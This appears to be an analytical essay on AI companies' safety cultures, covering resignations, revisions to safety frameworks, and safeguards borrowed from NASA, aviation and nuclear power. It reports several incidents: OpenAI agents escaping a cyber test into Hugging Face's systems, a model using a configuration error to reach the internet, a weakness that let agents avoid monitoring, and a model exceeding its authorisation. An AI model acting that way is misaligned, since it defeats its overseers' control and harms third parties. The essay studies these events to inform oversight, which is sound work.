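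David Robinson, who left OpenAI around the start of October 2026, criticised the company's long-standing reliance on iterative deployment in an essay for The Atlantic. Under this approach, OpenAI releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge. Robinson had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. He wants safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. Mint quotes him as blaming a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

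OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, so it could catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

Robinson saw a dozen launches from the inside, so he is a good witness to how OpenAI works. But Altman was already defending iterative deployment in 2023, so Robinson's essay is weak evidence that the culture got worse. OpenAI may have kept the same habits while its models became more dangerous, in which case its safety culture could be inadequate today without having weakened. Fixing problems after release is reasonable for a chatbot that gets facts wrong, but much riskier for an agent that can break into other people's computers.

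Mint also reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, had left earlier and that the company had dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The dismissals may have been justified, since every company has to protect some secrets, but they could still make colleagues more cautious about whom they tell when something worries them.

### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses that followed

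In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI says it worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had relied on its test system being isolated, and apparently did not know that the isolation had failed until Hugging Face went public.

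The research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

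These findings show that some precautions were poor, but not that they had become worse, since the same gaps may have existed earlier, when models were unable to exploit them.

OpenAI's response is some of the best evidence against a general decline. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, on models it was preparing to deploy.

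In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

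Reuters reported in late September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The two pauses were short, and both followed failures that could have led to lawsuits and lost customers, so even a company that cared only about profit might have paused. The shelved release is stronger evidence of caution, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the model went on sale, while it was promising investors rapid growth. But it also had a commercial reason to shelve the release, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. None of these decisions shows what OpenAI would do about a danger its customers would never notice.

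More than 1,100 employees also signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which suggests that ordinary staff support caution, not only the few people who resign. But signing a letter with a thousand others is easier than being the only person at a launch meeting to ask for a month's delay.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

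| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic does not train or deploy the model | No promise to pause regardless of what others do |
| A rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own requirements | Anthropic pauses only if it has a significant lead |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards for each decision | Risk Reports with provision for outside review, and a published roadmap of safety goals |

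Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy already had an exception for cases where a rival had created the risk, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to it. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic only 50% for its policy on halting development, though that was the joint highest score among the 12 companies they assessed.

Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement that it had learned a great deal in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new requirements for Risk Reports and outside review support that aim. But the company could have added them and kept its promise to pause, so they don't explain why it gave up the promise.

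New information about the danger doesn't explain it either. Anthropic has not announced that its models are safer than it expected, and Amodei said in November that the "most difficult safety work lies ahead of us". Anthropic may have changed its mind about whether pausing alone would help. If rivals will build the same thing two months later whatever Anthropic does, a pause delays the danger by two months at most and may put a less careful company in the lead.

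That is an argument about competition, and the new rule closely resembles a result in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where the leader takes full precautions only if its lead is large enough. Anthropic's reasoning may be correct, but if every company reasons this way, no company will pause in a close race.

Critics treat the change as a broken promise. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of academics and technology figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. The signatories include people who want faster AI development as well as people who want it to slow down. The non-profit Center for AI Safety announced its support for the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

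Critics are right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but it is unfair to say it did so "quietly" in Version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues single out that revision as one that came with extensive public reasoning, unlike the changes they criticise at other companies. The critics also have a point that some employees and investors may have chosen the company partly because of a promise that read as unconditional.

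Not every later change loosened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside group that can appoint and remove board members, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. By 8 July the company had issued *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Revisions this frequent make gradual drift harder to notice, although Anthropic publishes a log of the changes.

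### Growth and the stock market

When Anthropic started in 2021, most of its employees came from the AI safety community. By November 2026 it had more than 5,000 staff. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. These five sources, most of whom have left, can't represent the whole staff, but their account fits what one would expect when a company hires that quickly.

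Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026. In a farewell note quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". The Decoder links these pressures to the company's need to raise billions of dollars, but Sharma does not identify them in the quoted passage.

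WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left in September, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He was mainly objecting to building such powerful AI at all under present conditions. Someone could have made the same objection when Anthropic was founded, so it doesn't show that the company's standards have fallen since.

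Anthropic went public on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* It was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day and closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month. AI shares in general were falling, so the drop is weak evidence of what investors think of Anthropic's precautions.

Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, which should help them resist shareholders who want faster launches. They also have a lot to lose. *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an NDTV opinion column, estimates that each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion. Former employees told the columnist that the company's view on existential risk was hard to contradict. People who share that view are unlikely to dismiss safety tests as obstacles, but an employee who thinks a particular test is useless may find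 it hard to say so.

Anthropic defends itself by saying that it is trying to create "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful. When the company went public, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deploying AI systems. He told CNBC that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour but had chosen 90, and was using the spare capacity to build its models properly.

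Outsiders have one early check on this, from METR, which Anthropic gave access to internal data and staff. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that METR found the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. Faster development doesn't prove that Anthropic takes less care, but if a company's models improve twice as fast while its testing time stays the same, each week of testing has to cover twice as much new capability. METR published its findings two weeks before Amodei made his promise at the flotation, so they can't show whether he has kept it.

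METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other researchers cannot fully check METR's work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing what is speeding up Anthropic's AI R&D would show other companies how to go faster. That is a plausible safety reason, but a company would also want to withhold this information for purely commercial reasons.

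METR also disagreed with Anthropic about one of the company's thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. NASA staff who stayed confident after a result had exceeded their limit were letting a standard slip. Anthropic could be doing the same, or the threshold could be working as intended, giving a warning while the risk is still low. What Anthropic changes in response should make it easier to tell which.

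### Changes of wording at Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks in 2025, and Stelling and colleagues compared the versions line by line.

In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version of this commitment, it said only that it might give outside experts unredacted copies of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but now says only that it may.

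Google DeepMind had said it would be concerned by a model that could, for example, double the pace of AI research from its 2020–2024 rate. Its new text refers to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates, but gives no number. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who decides. A new provision lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond that of models competitors have already released.

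Neither company published clear reasons for these changes. Competition is the natural explanation for the new provision on rivals, but not necessarily for the rest. Google DeepMind may have removed the figure of twice the earlier rate because nobody could measure it reliably. McCandlish says that even with internal data, it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The companies may also have kept stricter internal rules than the ones they publish. But a precise public commitment lets outsiders catch a company breaking it, and these revisions made that harder, whatever the motive.

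Meta's framework has a similar weakness, although Stelling and colleagues don't report that it got worse. Its threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once a competitor sells a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model is no longer unique, even if the danger is just as great.

### What the scores and staff counts measure

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. On the criterion for risk culture, eight companies scored 10% or less. The chipmaker Nvidia had the highest risk culture score, 75%, for measures such as regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs.

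These scores rate documents, so a company could raise its score by adding a paragraph to its framework, or lose marks for leaving out something its staff do every day. Anthropic got 50% for risk culture because it requires regular training in information security, and xAI got the same for saying it might survey employees about future developments. xAI's score for treating the risks it identifies was only 5%, the lowest of all.

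The scores for encouraging staff to speak up are more useful, because they depend on promises that an employee could invoke. Anthropic scored 90% for allowing anonymous reports, protecting people who make them, and promising not to impose agreements that would stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI scored 25%, because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but has no commitment against retaliation. The scores don't measure whether managers keep such promises, and they can show improvement or decline only where a company has published two versions of its framework.

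A Bloomberg columnist, writing in an article that appeared in Mint, tried to measure AI companies' priorities by counting their safety staff. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

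OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low, but none would supply its own. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number, because people in all its key teams work on safety. That could easily be true, since an engineer who spends half her time on safeguards may have a job title that doesn't mention them. The search could also have overcounted, because it included short-term fellows and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. Nobody made the same count two years earlier, so the 3% is not evidence of a decline. The companies could settle the matter by publishing the numbers each year, using a consistent definition.

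### Which explanation fits

Competition or production pressure explains most of the documented changes, and the companies' own wording often points to it.

| Change | Date | Best explanation | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety team does not get its promised computing power | 2023–24 | Pressure to deliver products | OpenAI has not published how it divided its computing power |
| OpenAI adds a clause on rivals' releases | April 2025 | Competition | The conditions may prevent any real loosening |
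| xAI turns firm commitments into options | August 2025 | Unclear | No published reasons |
| Google DeepMind adds a provision on competitors | September 2025 | Competition | No published reasons |
| Anthropic drops its unilateral promise to pause | February 2026 | Competition | It may also have concluded that pausing alone does not work |
| Anthropic's culture comes under strain | By late 2026 | Rapid growth | Five sources, most of them former employees |

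The timing makes it less likely that the organised campaigns caused these events. Leading the Future launched only in August 2025, more than a year after Leike resigned and four months after OpenAI added its clause on rivals. xAI published its weaker version in August too, and Google DeepMind followed in September, so a new campaign had very little time to influence either text.

Only Anthropic's February revision came late enough for the campaigns to have plausibly contributed to it. By then the White House had publicly attacked the company, and the new policy took effect on the day Hegseth met Anthropic to demand that it drop its restrictions on military use. Despite the timing, his demand seems unlikely to have caused the revision, because Anthropic refused it and he had not mentioned the promise that the company gave way on.

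Older and less organised messages are harder to rule out as an influence. Andreessen published his manifesto in 2023, and people in the industry had already been arguing for years about whether caution holds back progress. These arguments may have made it easier for staff to accept a clause that competition had already made attractive. Nobody has measured this effect, and the changes are easy to explain without it.

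The people who resigned don't blame campaigns, at least in the statements that newspapers have quoted. Leike complained about products and Robinson about overconfidence. This is only weak evidence that campaigns had no influence, because employees may not know why their leaders changed their minds, and people may not notice when a campaign's framing has worked on them. But the people who resigned had good reason to mention outside influence if they had seen it.

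### No document links a campaign to a decision

None of the published policies, resignation statements or press reports about these changes links an influence campaign to a decision to weaken a precaution. There is therefore no direct evidence from AI companies for the second half of premise 5, that the campaigns' message reaches the people who decide.

The lack of evidence would count for more if outsiders could see how these companies make decisions, but AI companies rarely publish minutes of their launch meetings. Investigators obtained Boeing's minutes only after two crashes, and the tobacco companies' papers became public decades after their campaign began. Lawsuits may make some AI companies' minutes public, particularly now that Anthropic has public shareholders who can sue if they think it misled them.

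The most direct evidence that a campaign had weakened a company's precautions would be a board paper that cited the campaign's argument as a reason to cut one. Investigators would also need the company's earlier plan, to show that it had intended to do more. Sworn testimony from people at the board meeting could help establish whether the argument changed the decision.

If a company gave researchers its records, they could look for a campaign's influence without relying on anyone to admit it. They could compare pairs of launches with similar test results and a similar lead over rivals, one before employees had much exposure to the campaign and one after. If the company tested less before the later launch, and a company with less exposure did not reduce its testing, the campaign would be a more plausible cause. There may be too few launches for a firm answer, and models change so much between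 launches that good pairs would be hard to find.

There is better evidence of a message leading a company to promise more caution. Days after Coxon's warning spread through the industry, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and committed Anthropic to accepting independent evaluators inside the company. WPXI describes the essay as a response to Coxon. Amodei may have been planning it already, and a promise to slow down doesn't show that Anthropic has done so. But Coxon had worked at Anthropic and spoke under his own name, which probably made him harder for its leaders to ignore than an anonymous account that mocks "doomers".

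## Safeguards a company can build

Amodei's promise to slow down depends on Anthropic's leaders being willing to keep it, even when a rival is about to launch. A company can make such a promise harder to abandon by giving someone else the power to enforce it, or by deciding in advance which test results will stop a release. It probably needs several safeguards, because precautions can weaken in different ways. A safety office with a veto can't act on a fault that nobody reports, and a confidential reporting line doesn't help if managers refuse to move a launch date.

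### A safety office that can stop a release

Competition makes delay expensive, and the manager in charge of a launch feels this most. A company can give the final say on whether to launch to a separate safety office that has its own budget and reports directly to the board. The launch team then can't cut the office's funding, and a chief executive who wants to overrule it has to do so in front of the board.

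NASA tried a version of this after losing Columbia. Until then, the managers who had to meet the Shuttle's launch dates could also waive its technical requirements. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that an independent engineering authority control both the requirements and the waivers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as quoted by Graham Warwick in FlightGlobal. Harold Gehman, the board's chair, expected cost and schedule pressure to return within about 18 months. He wanted a permanent way to raise concerns without relying on top managers to step in, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*.

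By March 2004 NASA had a new engineering and safety centre doing independent tests and reviews, and it later created the technical authority. Twenty years later, its handling of Boeing's Starliner capsule suggests that these reforms had not stopped schedule and programme goals from influencing engineering decisions. Five of Starliner's thrusters failed as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier test flights, which had no crew, and NASA had accepted the risk without resolving doubts about how much heat the thrusters could take.

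The Space Review's *We failed them* describes NASA's February 2026 investigation report on the flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. The report's findings on the organisation draw on 66 interviews. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Thiokol's engineers faced the same reversal before Challenger's launch. In the five years before the Starliner flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date for 41 months, so it was under deadline pressure for most of that time. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, admitted that the goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, saw many of the problems with dissent that he and his colleagues had found when they studied the Columbia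 accident.

It is harder to say whether the technical authority itself lost its independence. In its 2025 report, NASA's outside safety panel listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. It set out four principles for technical authority, including assured independence from cost and schedule pressure (Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*). Even independent engineers need data to justify a veto, and the panel found that buying Starliner flights as a service had weakened NASA's technical oversight of the vehicle, which was still in development (SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*).

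NASA did make a cautious decision when it brought Starliner home empty. On the way down, a thruster in the crew module failed. If the one remaining backup had failed too, anyone on board would have died. The decision followed weeks of bitter argument, so it is unclear how much credit NASA's formal structure deserves.

The US Navy's experience with submarines is more encouraging. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters, cites the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which checks work on submarine hulls. The paper reports only one submarine lost since the programme began, the Scorpion. The Navy had cut safety-critical work from the Scorpion's overhaul to return it to service sooner. The cause of the sinking remains uncertain, though, and the programme covers too few vessels to show precisely how much it reduces risk.

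The Starliner case suggests that an AI company's safety office needs the raw test results and enough staff to analyse them, as well as a veto. The office's staff may also own shares that would lose value if a launch were delayed. The company could pay them mostly in cash, although they would still know that a delay could lower the value of their colleagues' shares.

### Limits fixed in advance

Even an independent office can rationalize a bad result if it has to decide each time what counts as bad. When a stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that the bank was vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, the department changed core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed when depositors withdrew their money.

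Large internet companies have a better method, called an error budget, for one type of risk. If a company decides that its service should be available 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once a team has used up that time, it stops launching new features and works on reliability. Leaders can usually overrule this, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues attribute the method's success to leaders who agreed in advance to value a reputation for reliability above the next launch. Customers notice when a service is down, which makes that agreement easier to keep than one about a danger they never see.

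The company can require the people who want to launch a system to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. This puts the burden of proof on them. The safety office then tries to find flaws in the safety case. Since absolute proof is impossible, the company also has to say beforehand how much evidence is enough.

A safety case can still fail if its evidence comes from a different system. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that its flight-control software, MCAS, had performed well on a military refuelling aircraft, but the version on the 737 MAX differed in important ways. A launch team at an AI company could make the same mistake by citing its previous model's safety record as evidence that a more capable model is safe.

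### An example: two days before launch

A hypothetical company has promised to add stronger safeguards before releasing any model that can complete more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. Two days before a launch, its new model completes 22 of 100 tasks.

The launch manager says the excess is noise. She may be right, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would typically score within about 4 percentage points of that on a 100-task test. But the true rate could just as well be 24%. If the launch team has to show that the model is within the limit, this uncertainty is a reason to wait.

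She then suggests rerunning the test on new tasks. If the model's true rate is 22%, a second run has about a 37% chance of coming in at or below the limit, and three more runs have about a 75% chance of producing at least one pass. The company should therefore combine the results of all the runs. With 400 tasks in total, the typical error falls to about 2 percentage points.

Next, an engineer finds that the answers to three of the tasks were visible in the files, and the model had completed all three. Without them, its score is 19 out of 97, or 19.6%, which is within the limit. Correcting the score is justified, but the engineer checked only tasks that the model had completed, and removing completed tasks can only lower the score. The safety office checks the rest and finds three that no model could have completed because a file was missing. Also removing these makes the score 19 out of 94,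 or 20.2%.

The manager can fairly object that a model at 20.2% is hardly more dangerous than one at 19.8%, and that 20% was a round number anyway. But if the company accepts 20.2% today, the next team can argue for 21%, much as each damaged O-ring made the next one easier to accept. The safety office could let a few vetted customers use the model while the team runs more tasks. If 20% is too strict, the company can raise it after this launch, so that nobody chooses the new limit to fit a particular score. When it does, it should record what it has learned since it set the old limit.

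### Making sure someone argues the other side

The obstacle frame probably has most influence when people in a meeting hear only about the cost of delay, as Druckman's experiments suggested. The briefing for a launch meeting could list that cost next to the harm a test is likely to prevent, with a different person responsible for each estimate. The company may know its daily sales to the dollar but can only guess at the harm, and people tend to trust the more precise number. Giving a range for both makes the comparison fairer, because the cost of a delay is uncertain too.

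Companies can also appoint someone to argue against a launch, though the evidence for this is weak. Kroll and colleagues cite research by Nemeth and others (2001) in which an assigned devil's advocate had limited effect if the dissent wasn't genuine or the group saw it as a formality. They think a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. A company might do better to invite a tester who has doubts to make the case than to assign a colleague who doesn't share them.

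In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007, a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. Someone who would hesitate to call a launch unsafe can more easily suggest how it might have gone wrong, because everyone has been asked to. This is a good reason to try premortems, which take perhaps an hour, but it isn't evidence that they prevent accidents. A team could also list alarming possibilities and launch the same day without investigating them. To avoid this, it could assign someone to investigate each serious possibility before the launch, and drop any that prove unfounded.

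More dissent doesn't always improve a decision. People argued a great deal about how to bring Starliner's crew home, and interviewees remembered yelling. The engineers said they lacked time to analyse the data, and the meetings had no published agenda, so people felt they had to attend every one in case the decision was made there. Some also thought that managers who presented data were lobbying. A clear agenda and a day to study the results might have helped more than another critic.

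### Confidential reporting and just culture

Employees who stay silent often fear the consequences of speaking up. A just culture reduces that fear by treating honest mistakes as lessons and punishing only recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing. Unlike a promise never to blame anyone, it does not protect someone who knowingly switches off a safeguard.

Aviation has the best-known reporting system of this kind. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of such near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty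 for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

Aviation workers send in tens of thousands of reports a year, which suggests they trust the reporting system. We can't infer from this how many accidents the reports have prevented, because flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, since it rises when people become more willing to report.

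An AI company would find it harder to protect the identities of staff who report concerns. If five people ran a test, a manager can probably guess which of them complained about it. An intermediary who combines reports from several teams would help, though the reports would arrive later and with less detail. A report is also useless if managers ignore it. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, testified that the company had systematically ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls' mental health. An AI company could reduce this risk by also sending each report to its safety office and telling staff how it responded.

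### What surveys can detect

By surveying staff regularly, a company could find out before anything goes wrong that they have become less willing to raise concerns. The best test of this comes from American nuclear power. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analysed 2,876 survey responses from 63 sites, or 97% of the country's nuclear plants. In the summer of 2010, employees rated 110 statements, such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", on a seven-point scale. The researchers kept 60 of the statements and compared each site's average score on those with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011. The table gives six of these measures.

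| Measure of performance | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Concerns that staff took to the regulator | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings that pointed to wider weaknesses | −0.39 | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
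| Injuries at work | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that sites with better survey scores had fewer problems. The statistically significant correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, so the survey scores accounted for roughly 7 to 20% of the differences between sites. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were significant and chance alone would produce about one.

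However, only three of the 11 measures correlated significantly in both years, and Morrow and colleagues found that the links were generally stronger and more consistent in the year of the survey. They also warn that one survey can't establish cause. Repeated unexpected shutdowns may lead a plant's staff to think less of its safety culture, rather than a poor safety culture causing the shutdowns. The injury rate, which had misled BP before the Texas City explosion, was the only measure without a significant correlation in either year.

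Some survey questions were much more useful than others. Sites where staff saw less of a "questioning attitude", which includes promptly reporting problems, had more complaints to the regulator in both years (correlations of −0.41 and −0.48). Employees there may have gone to the regulator because they had given up on their managers. Statements about the respondent's own duty to raise concerns predicted little, because nearly everyone strongly agreed with them. An AI company should therefore ask staff whether their colleagues report problems and how managers respond.

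Other studies give mixed results. Morrow and colleagues cite a five-year study by Neal and Griffin (2006), in which a group's safety climate predicted how safely its members behaved but not its accident rate the following year. In Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, a scale designed to measure safety culture at a nuclear plant did not distinguish between groups that should have differed.

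There are too few leading AI companies for anyone to repeat the nuclear study on them. Each company could follow its own survey scores over time, as a US nuclear contractor did in 2017 and 2020 when it compared two surveys with its performance records (EFCOG's *Interpretive Guide*, 2023). A company that doubles its staff in a year should report scores for long-serving and new employees separately. Otherwise, it won't know whether a change in scores means that people changed their minds or that the company hired different people. Managers shouldn't earn bonuses for high scores, since that would give them a reason to tell staff how to answer.

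### When safeguards become paperwork

A company can have all of these measures on paper without any of them affecting a decision. Kroll and colleagues argue that a company can't install a safety culture like software, because culture develops from people's history, incentives and power over one another. For example, a rule that lets a junior pilot overrule a captain works only if the airline has already decided to accept the consequences when that happens. Kroll and colleagues also describe companies that produce just enough documents to look compliant, and warn that a lot of irrelevant paperwork can be worse than none because it hides where the risk is.

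Published commitments are particularly easy to use as publicity. Stelling and colleagues gave Nvidia a high score for risk culture partly because Nvidia states in its framework that it embeds "risk-aware practices" in engineers' daily work, a statement another company could easily copy.

Kroll and colleagues don't conclude that companies should give up such practices. They praise error budgets, and say that some team training can substantially improve safety by helping junior staff challenge senior ones. They reject the focus on catastrophes from future AI that many people at these companies share, but their argument about organisations applies to those catastrophes as well as to other harms. A company can decide who is allowed to stop a launch, even though it can't order its staff to care about safety. Whether people use that power depends on what happened to those who used it before. Researchers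 still know little about how to change a culture deliberately. A literature review that PNNL, a US government laboratory, prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission called for more attention to how organisations create and maintain one.

A company can check whether a safeguard has become mere paperwork by asking when it last changed a decision. If a safety office has approved 20 launches in a row, its review may be a formality, or launch teams may be fixing problems before they ask for approval. The company can tell which by comparing earlier drafts of the safety cases with the final versions, because teams that take the review seriously will have added tests or protections.

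### What AI companies had adopted by late 2026

AI companies have adopted parts of most of these safeguards. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that a committee of its board could delay a release over safety concerns. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached a critical threshold. Anthropic has anonymous reporting, and Nvidia's framework includes safety drills.

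Setting limits in advance is the most common measure, but companies have sometimes changed those limits later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some AI companies recently revised their frameworks after models crossed earlier risk thresholds, or when new regulations took effect. Written reasons for such a revision can help outsiders judge whether it was justified, but only if the company publishes them.

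Nearly all of this comes from the companies' own documents, which describe what they intend to do. In a rare public case, an internal test result led OpenAI to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Audits of how AI companies run themselves are uncommon, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a safety office has ever turned anything down.

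## Safeguards from outside the company

A company's leaders can close a safety office they set up. If they come to see its tests mainly as delays, they can also cut its staff, appoint a more compliant head or loosen the limits it enforces. Leaders who still value the tests may drop them if rivals don't run them. An outside body can help with both problems because it doesn't answer to the company's leaders and can ask the same of every competitor.

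### Peer review in nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Later in 1979 the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry runs separately from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

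About every two years, INPO sends each American nuclear plant a team that includes staff from other companies' plants. The team spends about two weeks watching people work and comparing what it sees with the industry's best practice, which is usually stricter than the law. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the chief executives of all its members at a yearly meeting. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), treats the resulting pressure from other executives as one of INPO's main sources of influence.

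A poor rating can also cost a power company money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the power companies own, covers damage to their plants and the cost of long outages. It requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when it sets premiums.

Peer pressure did not always work by itself. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board blaming management, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO had more influence once the regulator had acted.

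American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output around 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every nuclear operator in the country joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and Hausman's results suggest that the later sale of many plants helped too. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid, damage that both INPO and the regulator had missed for years.

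AI companies lack several of the conditions that helped INPO. Most power companies in 1979 were local monopolies, so they lost little by showing an engineer from another company how they worked. They also expected an accident at one plant to threaten all the others. The same is partly true of AI companies, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. But OpenAI's customers can move to Anthropic after an incident, so Anthropic has a reason to welcome OpenAI's embarrassment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also shut down a power company that ignored its peers, and no AI regulator has that power over AI companies.

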